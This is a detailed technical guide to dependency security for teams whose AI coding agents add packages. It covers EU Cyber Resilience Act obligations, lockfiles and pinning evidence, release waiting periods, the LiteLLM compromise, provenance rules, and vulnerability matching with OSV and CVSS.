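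The CE check will rarely help with packages from npm or PyPI. The manufacturers' obligations generally don't cover free software that nobody monetises, and the act does not let the foundations that support such projects apply the marking. Article 25, *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes to assess open-source software, which could eventually provide a check for these packages.

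None of the recital's four examples is a direct check that a package is the one the developer meant to install. OpenSSF's guide lists authenticity second, after necessity. A team that based its criteria only on the recital would be poorly protected against invented package names.

The Commission published non-binding guidance on the act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer's own product must comply in full, but the manufacturer does not become responsible for making each open-source component comply individually. Article 13(6) also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to the maintainer and deal with it in the product. This responsibility lasts for the product's support period, normally at least five years, so a package that an agent adds can create work for years.

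The act covers software that customers download or install. Software that runs only on the supplier's servers is usually outside it, although the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) note an exception for remote services that a manufacturer's own product needs in order to function.

The reporting duty already gives companies a practical reason to know what their products contain. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, including products sold before the main obligations begin. When the vulnerability is in a third-party package, companies can use the lockfiles of released versions to find which products include it, and the approved list to find someone who knows why it is there.

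## Choosing which versions to allow

An approved entry such as `python-dateutil`, versions `>=2.9,<3`, still allows several releases. Old releases accumulate advisories. A release from an hour ago has none, but perhaps only because nobody has looked at it yet.

Teams tend to write a separate rule for each risk, and these rules can contradict each other. For example, Sharma and colleagues' tool requires an agent to use the latest release, while a waiting period blocks any release younger than a set age. On the day a new version comes out, no version satisfies both. Akaike (2026), in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age*, describes a similar conflict in which the update bot Dependabot keeps proposing updates that npm will not install, because the waiting period is set only in npm.

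### What pins, ranges, lockfiles and hashes guarantee

| Method | What stays the same between installs | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Range, such as `^1.2.0` | The major version | The exact release and everything it brings in |
| Exact pin, such as `1.2.0` | The version of that direct dependency | Its transitive dependencies |
| Lockfile without hashes | The version of every package | The file that the registry supplies for a version |
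| Lockfile with hashes | The exact file for every package | Nothing, until someone updates the lockfile |

None of these methods shows that the code is safe. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the team locked, and that file may already have been malicious.

Some apparent pins don't guarantee which code will be used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that `pip freeze` does not produce a proper lockfile, because it records versions without hashes. It also recommends that GitHub workflows refer to a commit hash, since the owner of a repository can move a tag to different code. Sharma and colleagues' agents wrote `actions/checkout@v4`, which refers to a tag and so in practice works like a version range.

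A lockfile has to change whenever an agent adds a dependency. For work that doesn't add one, the agent can run `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lockfile lists and fails if the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`. `npm install` can resolve versions again and rewrite the lockfile, so the team's version rule has to apply when the agent runs it.

### Evidence on pinning

Security guides often recommend exact pins because a pinned project doesn't pick up a malicious update automatically. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested this advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. The study pinned direct dependencies by removing the `^` and `~` signs from each manifest, then used npm to resolve the original and pinned manifests as they would have resolved on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

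| Average per project | Original manifest | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency declarations that accept new releases automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the ways a malicious update could arrive and raised the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27%. The benefit is small because a project can pin only its direct dependencies, and the median GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

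He and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for project size, and found that pinning increases the number of openings once a project has about 498 dependencies. This applied to 26% of the GitHub repositories. The cause is the way npm shares packages. If a project declares `^1.2.0` of a library and another dependency needs `^1.3.0`, npm can install one copy that suits both. If the project pins 1.2.0, npm has to install two copies, and each may bring in further packages with ranges of their own. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so the pin would cause a conflict instead.

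The simulation probably overstates the drawbacks of pinning for a team that keeps its pins up to date. It pinned each package to the lowest version its range allowed, although a real team would normally pin the version it had installed, and it assumed that nobody updated a pin for a year. The paper's title also sounds broader than its finding. He and colleagues object to pinning direct dependencies in the manifest, but recommend that applications commit a lockfile, which fixes the transitive dependencies too. Only 44% of the GitHub repositories had committed one. A lockfile helps libraries less because npm ignores it when another project installs the library.

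Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, compared types of version rule in npm, PyPI and Cargo, the Rust package manager. They used survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event. Dependencies were least likely to become vulnerable under ranges like `^1.2.0`, and least likely to become outdated under ranges that also accept new major versions. The first result makes sense because ranges like `^1.2.0` accept bug-fix and feature releases, which usually carry the security fixes (*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, 2025).

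For an application, then, a sensible policy is to set a version range in the manifest, commit a lockfile with hashes, and update that lockfile regularly. This policy does not specify how old a release must be before it enters the lockfile.

### What a waiting period would have stopped

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many language models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that the project used, and then obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM. They uploaded versions that stole passwords and keys when installed. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports a slightly longer exposure of about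 three hours.

By either figure, every install that used a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions. The number of machines protected could have been lower than 119,000, because automated builds can download the same package many times.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time were unpinned and fetched the latest version. The estimate depends on LiteLLM's normal traffic, which PyPI puts at 15–20 million installs a week. Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day would lower the share to about a third. Xie (2026) claims in *VibeGuard* that AI tools often write loose version ranges and leave out lockfiles, but gives no data on how often. Many projects left LiteLLM unpinned, whether or not they used an agent.

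Projects that had locked an earlier LiteLLM version were safe as long as they installed from the lockfile. An agent that added LiteLLM to a new project that morning had no earlier lockfile entry, so only a waiting period for new releases or pinning an older version would have helped.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Half of the 41 malicious releases were removed within 3.1 hours. Strictly waiting one day after publication before installing a release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The registry's removal time for the remaining release is unknown.

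These numbers make waiting periods look somewhat more effective than they are, because they come from attacks that people discovered, mostly on popular packages. He and colleagues cite an older average of 209 days for reporting and removing a malicious package. If an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, the package may have hardly any users to notice the malware, so waiting a week offers little protection.

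A waiting period also helps only if somebody finds the malware before it ends. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and fewer users would be able to report malware if everyone waited a week. But security researchers who scan new uploads can find malware before anyone installs it, so waiting would probably still have some benefit.

### How long to wait

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them set a waiting period, and none had dropped it entirely by the end. A repository can set a different wait for each package ecosystem. Of the 244 general waits in force at the end, 157 (64.3%) were seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days.

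This is weak evidence that seven days is the right length. In 43 of the 92 cases with a known motive, the maintainers were responding to a warning from a security checker such as zizmor. By default, zizmor flags any wait shorter than seven days, so many of these maintainers may have chosen seven days just to clear the warning. Dependabot has since made three days its default.

A seven-day wait still seems reasonable because few of the reconstructed attacks lasted longer than one day. Among releases with a known removal time, the 14-day wait in Acme's policy file would not have blocked any more than a seven-day wait. A longer wait also delays ordinary bug fixes, including security fixes that maintainers release before they publish an advisory.

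### Setting the wait in a package manager

Dependabot's waiting period applies only to the updates that Dependabot proposes. It doesn't affect an agent that runs `npm install`, so the team also needs to set a waiting period in the package manager. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) tracks these settings, which differ in name and unit between package managers.

| Tool | Setting | Value for seven days | Minimum version | How to exempt a package |
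|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | `7` | 11.10.0 | `min-release-age-exclude`, from 11.17.0 |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | `10080` | 10.16 | `minimumReleaseAgeExclude` |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | `10080` | 4.10.0 | `npmPreapprovedPackages` |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | `"P7D"` | 0.9.17 | `exclude-newer-package` |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | `P7D` | 26.1 | `P0D`, which lifts the wait for the whole command |

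The units for a minimum release age are easy to get wrong, because a value of `7` means seven days in npm and seven minutes in pnpm. uv and pip also accept a fixed date, which makes builds repeatable but blocks every later release until someone changes the date.

Old versions of a package manager may not enforce a waiting period for new releases. According to the cloud provider AWS, pip 25 silently ignores the setting, so a team has to check which version its agents run. npm has no waiting period by default. pnpm 11 has a default of one day, but it accepts a younger release if no older one fits the requested version range. If the team sets the waiting period itself, pnpm 11.1.3 and later versions enforce it strictly.

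When npm refuses a release for being too new, its error message is misleading. In an example from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, npm reports that it found no matching version and suggests that the version probably doesn't exist. An agent could easily conclude that it had made up the version number. A team should tell its agents about the waiting period and what to do when this error appears.

Release dates can also be misleading. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot calculates a release's age from the date of the commit behind its tag, so a new release of a 100-day-old commit would immediately pass a seven-day wait.

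Cargo has a built-in waiting period only in experimental builds, and the maintainers of Go and Composer, the PHP package manager, are still discussing one. The blog post reports finding no discussion of one for Maven or Gradle. Teams that use any of these tools need a registry proxy to enforce the wait. Teams also need a proxy if their agent has free use of the command line, since it can override the package manager's setting with a flag.

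### Checking how a release was published

Another clue is how a release reached the registry. Many projects publish from an automated workflow, which can attach provenance, a signed record of the workflow that produced the release. npm and PyPI also support trusted publishing, which lets a registered workflow upload releases without a long-lived token. An attacker with a stolen token can upload a release directly, so that release may lack the provenance or trusted-publishing record that earlier ones had.

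pnpm introduced an optional rule based on this in November 2025, called `no-downgrade`. In pnpm 10, it ranks trusted publishing above provenance, and provenance above nothing. It refuses a stable release that ranks below any earlier stable release of the same package.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 of them (1.6%) failed to install. Of 997 recently updated packages, 76 (7.6%) failed. One release, `semver` 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. A maintainer published that release by hand in 2023 to give people still on an older major version a security fix. pnpm flags it as a possible takeover, so the rule blocks a fix that many projects need.

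The rule can detect an attack only if an earlier release had stronger evidence than the malicious one. This condition held for 289 of 1,654 attacked npm packages, so the rule could have detected attacks on at most 17.5% of them. The uncertainty range is 6.5% to 43.9%, and two large campaigns account for about half of the 289 packages. In the 12 reconstructed attacks, the rule flags 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those 17 by adding their own evidence. LiteLLM had published no such evidence before it was attacked, so this kind of rule would have allowed the malicious versions.

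A strict one-day wait keeps out 12 of the 17 flagged releases, and the rule catches the other five. The rule would catch only one release that a seven-day wait misses. A team that already waits seven days can probably leave the rule off, or use it to prompt a review instead of blocking the install.

Teams that turn on pnpm's provenance check should exempt exact versions rather than whole packages. The check blocks `axios` 0.30.3, a genuine release that the maintainers published without provenance. Anyone who exempts the whole package to get that release would also admit 0.30.4, which came from an attacker. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages.

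### A rule for selecting a version

A single rule can replace the separate requirements for new and old releases by selecting the newest release that has passed the waiting period and has no unacceptable advisory. A script can apply this rule in five steps.

1. List the stable releases in the approved range.
2. Remove any that are less than seven days old.
3. Remove any with an advisory that the team does not accept. The section on known vulnerabilities explains how to match them.
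4. Choose the newest remaining release, and record its version and hash in the lockfile.
5. If no release remains, stop and report the reason.

Suppose an agent wants to add an imaginary package, `parceltools`, on 20 March. The approved range is `>=4.1,<5`.

| Version | Published | Age in days | Serious advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.0 | 10 January | 69 | No | Allowed, but not the newest |
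| 4.2.0 | 1 March | 19 | No | Chosen |
| 5.0.0 | 5 March | 15 | No | Outside the approved range |
| 4.3.0 | 11 March | 9 | Yes, fixed in 4.3.1 | Refused |
| 4.3.1 | 16 March | 4 | No | Too new |

A rule requiring the latest release would have picked 5.0.0, or 4.3.1 if limited to the range. A waiting period alone would have picked 4.3.0, which has a serious flaw. If the team also uses a tool that corrects outdated versions, that tool should treat 4.2.0 as the latest until 23 March, when 4.3.1 becomes seven days old.

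Now suppose the flaw affects every release from 4.1.0 to 4.3.0. Only 4.3.1 fixes it, and 4.3.1 is too new, so the script finds nothing to install. If the agent is adding `parceltools` for the first time, it can usually wait three days, because the project doesn't have the flaw yet. If customers are already running 4.2.0, waiting leaves them exposed, and the team needs an exemption.

Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. This is reasonable for a bot that only opens pull requests, as long as the project's build doesn't install the new release before someone approves it. An agent that installs packages on its own needs a person's permission to skip the wait. The security team should handle these requests and have someone on call outside working hours. As with requests for new packages, the person who gives permission should not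 be the developer who started the agent's task.

The reviewer should confirm that a published advisory names 4.3.1 as the fixed version. Release notes are not enough, since an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix. Comparing the code with 4.3.0 also helps, as does checking that the project published both releases the same way.

The exemption should cover only 4.3.1 and its hash. An exemption for "the latest version" would also cover a 4.3.2 that an attacker published an hour later. Any new transitive dependency still has to pass the waiting period or get its own exemption. Pip needs particular care here because `P0D` lifts the wait for every package in the command. The reviewer should compare the old and new lockfiles and query any change other than the one to `parceltools`. The exemption can expire on 23 March, when the ordinary rule would allow 4.3.1.

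## Screening for known vulnerabilities

To reject releases with serious advisories, a script first has to find the advisories that apply to each package. Scanners such as npm audit, pip-audit and OSV-Scanner automate most of this procedure:

1. Resolve the full dependency tree, including transitive dependencies.
2. Identify each package by its ecosystem, name and version.
3. Ask an advisory database for records about that package.
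4. Compare the version with the affected range in each record.
5. Rank the matches by how bad the flaw is, how likely an attack is, and whether the project uses the flawed code.
6. Decide whether to block the change, schedule a fix or accept the risk.

The first four steps need no judgement, so a program can do them without a language model. The results are only as good as the records in the database.

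### Where advisories come from

Four systems supply most of the records of known vulnerabilities. One is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbering scheme. Authorised organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub, give each flaw an identifier such as CVE-2023-32681 and publish a short description. Other databases use the identifier to refer to the same flaw.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every CVE into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each one. The product names follow a scheme called CPE, which suits packages badly. For example, CVE-2023-32681 is a flaw in requests, a popular Python library for making web requests. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the product as `python:requests` in *CVE-2023-32681*, while the CVE record reproduced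 by GCVE, another vulnerability database, gives the vendor as `psf`. A scanner has to match both to the package `requests` on PyPI.

Curators of the GitHub Advisory Database match each flaw in advance to the package's name in its registry and check the affected versions against the release history. They draw on CVE records and on advisories that maintainers write in their own repositories. GitHub can also issue CVE identifiers, so it adds to the CVE records as well as using them.

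OSV, Google's open vulnerability database, collects records from GitHub, language communities such as Python's, and Linux distributions, and puts them in one format. It also converts CVE records directly. The same flaw can therefore appear several times under different identifiers. The *Open Source Vulnerability format* has an `aliases` field that lets a scanner merge the duplicates.

Vulnerability records sometimes start outside the CVE system. GCVE's *GHSA-j8r2-6x86-q33q* (2023) shows that GitHub finished reviewing the 2023 `requests` flaw on 22 May, four days before NVD published its entry.

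### The databases in late 2026

The number of new CVEs has more than doubled in a year. The vulnerability data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, the forecast for the full year was about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026), but the count had passed 67,000 by 18 September (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If these counts are comparable, about 30,000 CVEs appeared in the following eight weeks, roughly twice the earlier daily rate.

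VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise in CVEs to people searching code with AI. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of the year's CVEs, so most of the AI-assisted searching must be happening elsewhere. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing old backlogs and more projects publishing advisories on GitHub. Some of the entries aren't vulnerabilities. Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) notes that the Linux kernel team, the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025, assigns identifiers to bugs that only might be security flaws.

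NIST had a backlog even before the surge, although it enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that US federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). It moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE had already supplied one.

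GitHub's curators are also behind. They published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). That is more than a third of the roughly 4,100 that GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports for all of 2025. Even so, starting in mid-April, review times grew to about a week, and then to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. GitHub says it handles critical flaws first and that its reviewed records are as accurate as before, but it offers no independent check of their accuracy.

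For screening packages, GitHub's delay probably matters more than NIST's. Dependency scanners rely heavily on GitHub's reviewed records, which already contain registry names and version ranges. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes a study which found that only 23,563 of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, about 8%, had completed review. A team whose scanner depends on NVD's product names may miss low-priority CVEs, because those CVEs may never receive product names.

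Improvement in CVE records looks slow. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a plan to improve them, but the plan sets no targets or deadlines. Even getting a CVE identifier can take weeks or months, according to a security executive interviewed for IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

### Resolving and identifying packages

A scanner should read the lockfile, because a range in the manifest such as `>=2.30` could resolve to a vulnerable version on one machine and a fixed one on another. If the project has no lockfile, the scanner has to run the resolver, preferably with a dry-run command that doesn't execute package code.

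Even a complete lockfile omits source code that one package has copied from another, because the resolver doesn't treat the copy as a dependency. For example, pip includes its own copy of requests. Screening can also miss vulnerabilities in private packages, because public databases rarely have records about them.

A scanner needs a package's ecosystem, name and version together, because the same software can have different names and version numbers in different ecosystems. OSV's *ALPINE-CVE-2026-25645* (2026) describes a flaw in requests as Alpine Linux distributes it, where the package is called `py3-requests` and the fixed version is `2.33.1-r0`. On PyPI, the package is called `requests` and the same flaw was fixed in 2.33.0. A scanner that looked up `py3-requests` on PyPI might report nothing.

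For requests 2.30.0, the query to OSV contains just these three facts:

```json
{
  "package": {"ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "requests"},
  "version": "2.30.0"
}
```

### Matching a version with a range

An OSV record describes affected versions as a series of events. "Introduced" marks the release in which the flaw first appeared, and "fixed" marks the release that removed it. The code that Go, a programming language from Google, uses for this comparison goes through the events in version order:

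```text
affected = false
for each event, from lowest version to highest:
    if not affected and the event is "introduced":
        affected = (event version is 0) or (v >= event version)
    else if affected and the event is "fixed":
        affected = (v < event version)
return affected
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2023-74* (2023) is the Python community's record for CVE-2023-32681. The flaw can send the password for a proxy server to the website that the program is visiting. The record has one "introduced" event, 2.3.0, and one "fixed" event, 2.31.0. For version 2.30.0, the calculation is:

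1. `affected` starts as false.
2. At "introduced 2.3.0", 2.30.0 is at least 2.3.0, because 30 is greater than 3. `affected` becomes true.
3. At "fixed 2.31.0", 2.30.0 is lower, so `affected` stays true.

Version 2.30.0 is vulnerable. The record also lists every affected release, and 2.30.0 is the last one, so the two methods agree. For version 2.31.0, the third step would return false.

The script must compare the parts of a version as numbers. A text comparison would correctly flag 2.30.0 but would clear 2.9.0, which the record lists as affected. The character 9 comes after 3, so 2.9.0 would appear to be newer than 2.31.0.

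A maintainer sometimes fixes a vulnerability separately in two major versions. Suppose a record lists the events introduced 1.0.0, fixed 1.5.0, introduced 2.0.0 and fixed 2.3.0. The first event marks version 1.6.0 as affected, and the second marks it as unaffected. The last two don't apply because 1.6.0 is lower than 2.0.0. A script that used only the lowest and highest versions in the record would wrongly flag 1.6.0.

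Some records give a "last affected" version instead of a "fixed" one. OSV advises publishers to prefer "fixed" because scanners then miss fewer vulnerabilities. If a record lists 1.4.0 as the last affected version and the maintainers then release 1.4.1 without repairing the flaw, a scanner will treat 1.4.1 as safe until somebody corrects the record. Go's short function ignores "last affected" events, so a scanner for other ecosystems needs an extra branch to handle them.

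Requests 2.30.0 has at least two more flaws. One can leak passwords from a `.netrc` file, which stores website logins, when a program opens a specially written web address. OSV's *GHSA-9hjg-9r4m-mvj7* (2025) lists every version before 2.32.4 as affected. The other involves a function that extracts files from zip archives, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2275* (2026) lists versions before 2.33.0 as affected. If an agent updated to 2.31.0 because the first record named that version, the package would still have both of these flaws. The scanner therefore has to check the proposed replacement against all the records, not just the one that prompted the update.

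### When another package prevents the fix

A project may not be able to choose the fixed version of a transitive dependency. In this invented example, a project uses `parceltools` 4.2.0, which requires `labelparser>=1.4,<2`, and the resolver has picked `labelparser` 1.6.0. A new advisory lists 1.2.0 as the first vulnerable version of `labelparser` and 2.0.1 as the fixed version, which `parceltools` 4.2.0 does not allow.

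Version 2.0.1 of `labelparser` fixes the vulnerability, but `parceltools` excludes it. If an agent adds that version to the manifest, pip will report a conflict and stop. npm can install both versions, so the tests may pass and the manifest will show the fixed version while `parceltools` keeps using 1.6.0. A scan of the lockfile would still find the old copy.

The best remedy is usually a newer release of `parceltools` that accepts `labelparser` 2. If there isn't one, the maintainers of `labelparser` might agree to publish a fix for version 1. The team can also force `labelparser` 2 with npm's `overrides` setting or uv's `override-dependencies`, but the maintainers of `parceltools` may never have tested that combination. If none of these options works, the team must replace `parceltools` or accept the flaw for a limited time.

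Reports that a patch is available can make repairs sound easier than they are, because constraints from other packages may prevent a project from installing the patched release. In *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their estimate of repair effort ignores these constraints and measures only the distance to the nearest safe release.

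### Severity and the likelihood of an attack

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score out of 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

According to the answers in OSV's record for the `.netrc` flaw, an attacker can work over the network without an account, but the attack is complex and needs a user to do something. It does not spread beyond the vulnerable component. It can expose confidential data but cannot alter data or stop the service. CVSS 3.1 gives each answer a weight and combines them:

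- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62
- Score: 3.60 + 1.62 = 5.22, which the standard rounds up to 5.3

If the attack were simple, the weight of 0.44 would become 0.77 and the score would be 6.5. Scorers can disagree on such answers. NIST compared VulnCheck's answers with its own, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026) gives an agreement score of 84.4%. In one case, VulnCheck judged that an attacker needed no privileges, while NIST thought that an attacker with local access would normally have some. Because NIST now rarely adds a second score, fewer of these disagreements will be noticed.

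The base score also doesn't reflect the project or whether anyone is attacking the flaw. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, addresses the second gap by estimating the probability that attackers will try to exploit a CVE somewhere in the next 30 days. For the zip flaw in requests, GCVE records an EPSS score of 0.00194 on 14 November 2026, or about one chance in 500, which is higher than the scores of only 9% of scored flaws. EPSS doesn't estimate a particular company's chance of being attacked, and it can't score an advisory that has no CVE identifier.

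Lists of exploited vulnerabilities record flaws that attackers have already used. The best known is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. VulnCheck maintains another and added 1,363 flaws to it in 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A listing is a strong reason to act quickly, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of safety, because someone has to detect an attack before the flaw can be listed.

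VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and says this share has been stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the share at about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit (The Indian Express, *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*). But if the share stays level while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

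A threshold based only on CVSS would miss some of the flaws that attackers use most. VulnCheck identified 127 CVEs that attackers used in 2026 to steal passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that medium-severity flaws made up 6% of that list but drew 23% of the recorded attempts. Many of the targets were open-source packages of the kind agents install. In October, 68,000 of the 99,000 recorded attempts targeted a flaw in the web framework Next.js. VulnCheck recorded these attempts on decoy servers, so they measure how often attackers try a flaw, not how often they succeed.

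CISA dropped fixed repair deadlines in June 2026. It now asks organisations to start with exploited flaws and with machines accessible from the internet.

### Does the project call the vulnerable code?

Reachability analysis checks whether the project can run the flawed part of a package. It suits the zip flaw in requests because, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25645*, ordinary use of the library is safe and only applications that call `extract_zipped_paths()` directly are affected. A developer could search the project for that name in a few seconds.

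Tools that automate this usually build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and look for a path from the project to the flawed function. They can miss a path if the code chooses which functions to call while it is running. A path in the graph also doesn't prove that an attack is possible. For example, Requests 2.30.0 itself calls `extract_zipped_paths()` when it verifies a website's certificate, so a call graph could show the function as reachable in almost any project that uses HTTPS. But the function extracts a file only when it receives a path inside a zip archive, which is rare in ordinary use.

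Another kind of tool records which functions run during tests or in production. A recorded function is definitely in use, but one that is missing from the record may still run at other times. Tests are a particularly poor basis for ruling out code as unused, since they covered only 20% of calls to transitive dependencies in the Java projects that Hejderup and Gousios studied.

Both approaches require knowing which function is flawed, but many advisories name only the package and the affected versions. An agent's next change can also make unused code reachable. A "not reachable" result can justify delaying a repair, but the finding should stay open, and the tool should repeat the analysis whenever the code changes.

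### Where scanners go wrong

A scanner can report a flaw that the project doesn't have or miss one that it does have. The requests records contain possible causes of both mistakes.

PYSEC-2023-74 lists two ranges of affected code. The range for PyPI releases starts at 2.3.0, but the range for source code commits includes everything before the fix. A scanner that matched commits would flag code from before 2.3.0, when the flaw did not yet exist. The record also has no severity score, although OSV's *CVE-2023-32681* (2023) gives the same flaw 6.1. A tool that treated a missing score as zero would rank the flaw last, so tools should first look for a score under the record's aliases.

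A scanner can miss a known flaw when its database adds the record later than others do. GitHub published its record of the `.netrc` flaw in June 2025, but the equivalent in the Python community's database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1872* (2026), is dated 7 July 2026. A scanner that used only the Python database could have missed the flaw for almost 13 months. Querying OSV covers both sources but returns some duplicates.

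A wrong package name in an advisory is harder to notice because it produces no error. GitHub's curators regularly receive advisories for a package called "foo" that don't specify whether it is `foo` on npm, `python-foo` on PyPI or an unrelated package on Maven. If they chose the wrong one, projects that use the vulnerable package would receive no alert.

A scanner's error rate therefore depends on the ecosystem, the database and the date of the test. A team can first check its own setup by scanning a lockfile that contains requests 2.30.0. The scan should list all three flaws once each.

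### A clean result does not mean a safe package

When a scanner reports no vulnerabilities, it has found no matching record. The package may be sound, malicious, or so obscure that nobody has examined it.

Vulnerability databases describe accidental flaws in legitimate software. Malware detection looks for signs of harmful intent, for example by searching a new upload for code that reads passwords and sends them to an unfamiliar server. It can therefore catch a malicious package before anyone has published a record of it. In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious versions were available for more than two hours before PyPI quarantined them. A scanner that depended on published advisories would probably have missed them for much of that time.

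There are also databases of known malware, such as OpenSSF's malicious-packages project, whose entries have identifiers that start with `MAL`. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* counts 192,742 malicious packages in 2025, four times the number of CVEs, but 142,256 of them date from November. Without those, the two totals would be about equal. Mondoo, which sells security software, says traditional scanners miss these packages because they have no CVE identifiers, though this is true only of tools that search nothing but CVEs. GitHub now imports the OpenSSF records, as its *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains, so a scanner can check for known malware if someone has configured it to do so.

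### Scanning again after approval

New vulnerabilities can become known in a package version that hasn't changed. A project that upgraded to requests 2.32.4 in June 2025 fixed the `.netrc` leak, but that same version matched the record for the zip flaw when the record appeared in March 2026.

A program rescans by comparing the saved lockfile with the current database, without installing anything, so a daily scan takes little compute. The scan should cover the lockfile of every release that customers still use, because the main code may already have moved to a newer version. It should also check old records again, since curators correct them. The `.netrc` record, for example, dates from June 2025 but last changed in February 2026.

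Scanning more than once a day would usually gain little because GitHub takes weeks to review some advisories. For a few important packages, the team can instead subscribe to the maintainers' own announcements. Speed does occasionally matter, as when VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded an attack on a flaw in refrigeration controllers 1 hour 40 minutes after the flaw appeared in NVD.

### A rule for new and inherited findings

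OWASP advises teams to make builds fail when a dependency has a known vulnerability, whoever wrote the code. Taken literally, this would block a spelling correction because someone published an advisory overnight, and it could block an urgent, unrelated fix. Developers would soon look for a way to turn the check off.

A better rule treats the flaws that a change adds more strictly than those already in the project. The scanner checks the lockfiles from the main code and the agent's pull request against the same copy of the database. A finding is new if it appears only in the pull request, and inherited if it appears in both. With different copies, an advisory published between the two scans would make an inherited flaw look like one the agent added.

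The scanner should compare the advisories that apply before and after a change, not the package versions. Singla and colleagues count a vulnerability as introduced when a change selects a vulnerable version that the project did not have before. That definition suits a study of agents' choices, but as a blocking rule it would reject an update from requests 2.30.0 to 2.31.0. It would do so because 2.31.0 has two known flaws, even though the update removes one flaw and adds none.

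The severity threshold for new findings can then be zero. The agent has only just chosen the package, so switching to another version is usually easy, and there is little reason to debate whether a score of 5.3 is acceptable. If every permitted version has an advisory, the security team can grant the usual 30-day exemption.

Inherited findings don't block unrelated work, but each one gets a deadline. The times below are suggestions for a team to adjust.

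| Inherited finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Known malware | Stop builds and investigate immediately |
| On a list of exploited vulnerabilities | Repair within 3 days |
| CVSS of 9.0 or more, EPSS of 10% or more, or no score available | Repair or assess within 14 days |
| Anything else, including flaws that seem unreachable | Include in the next monthly update |

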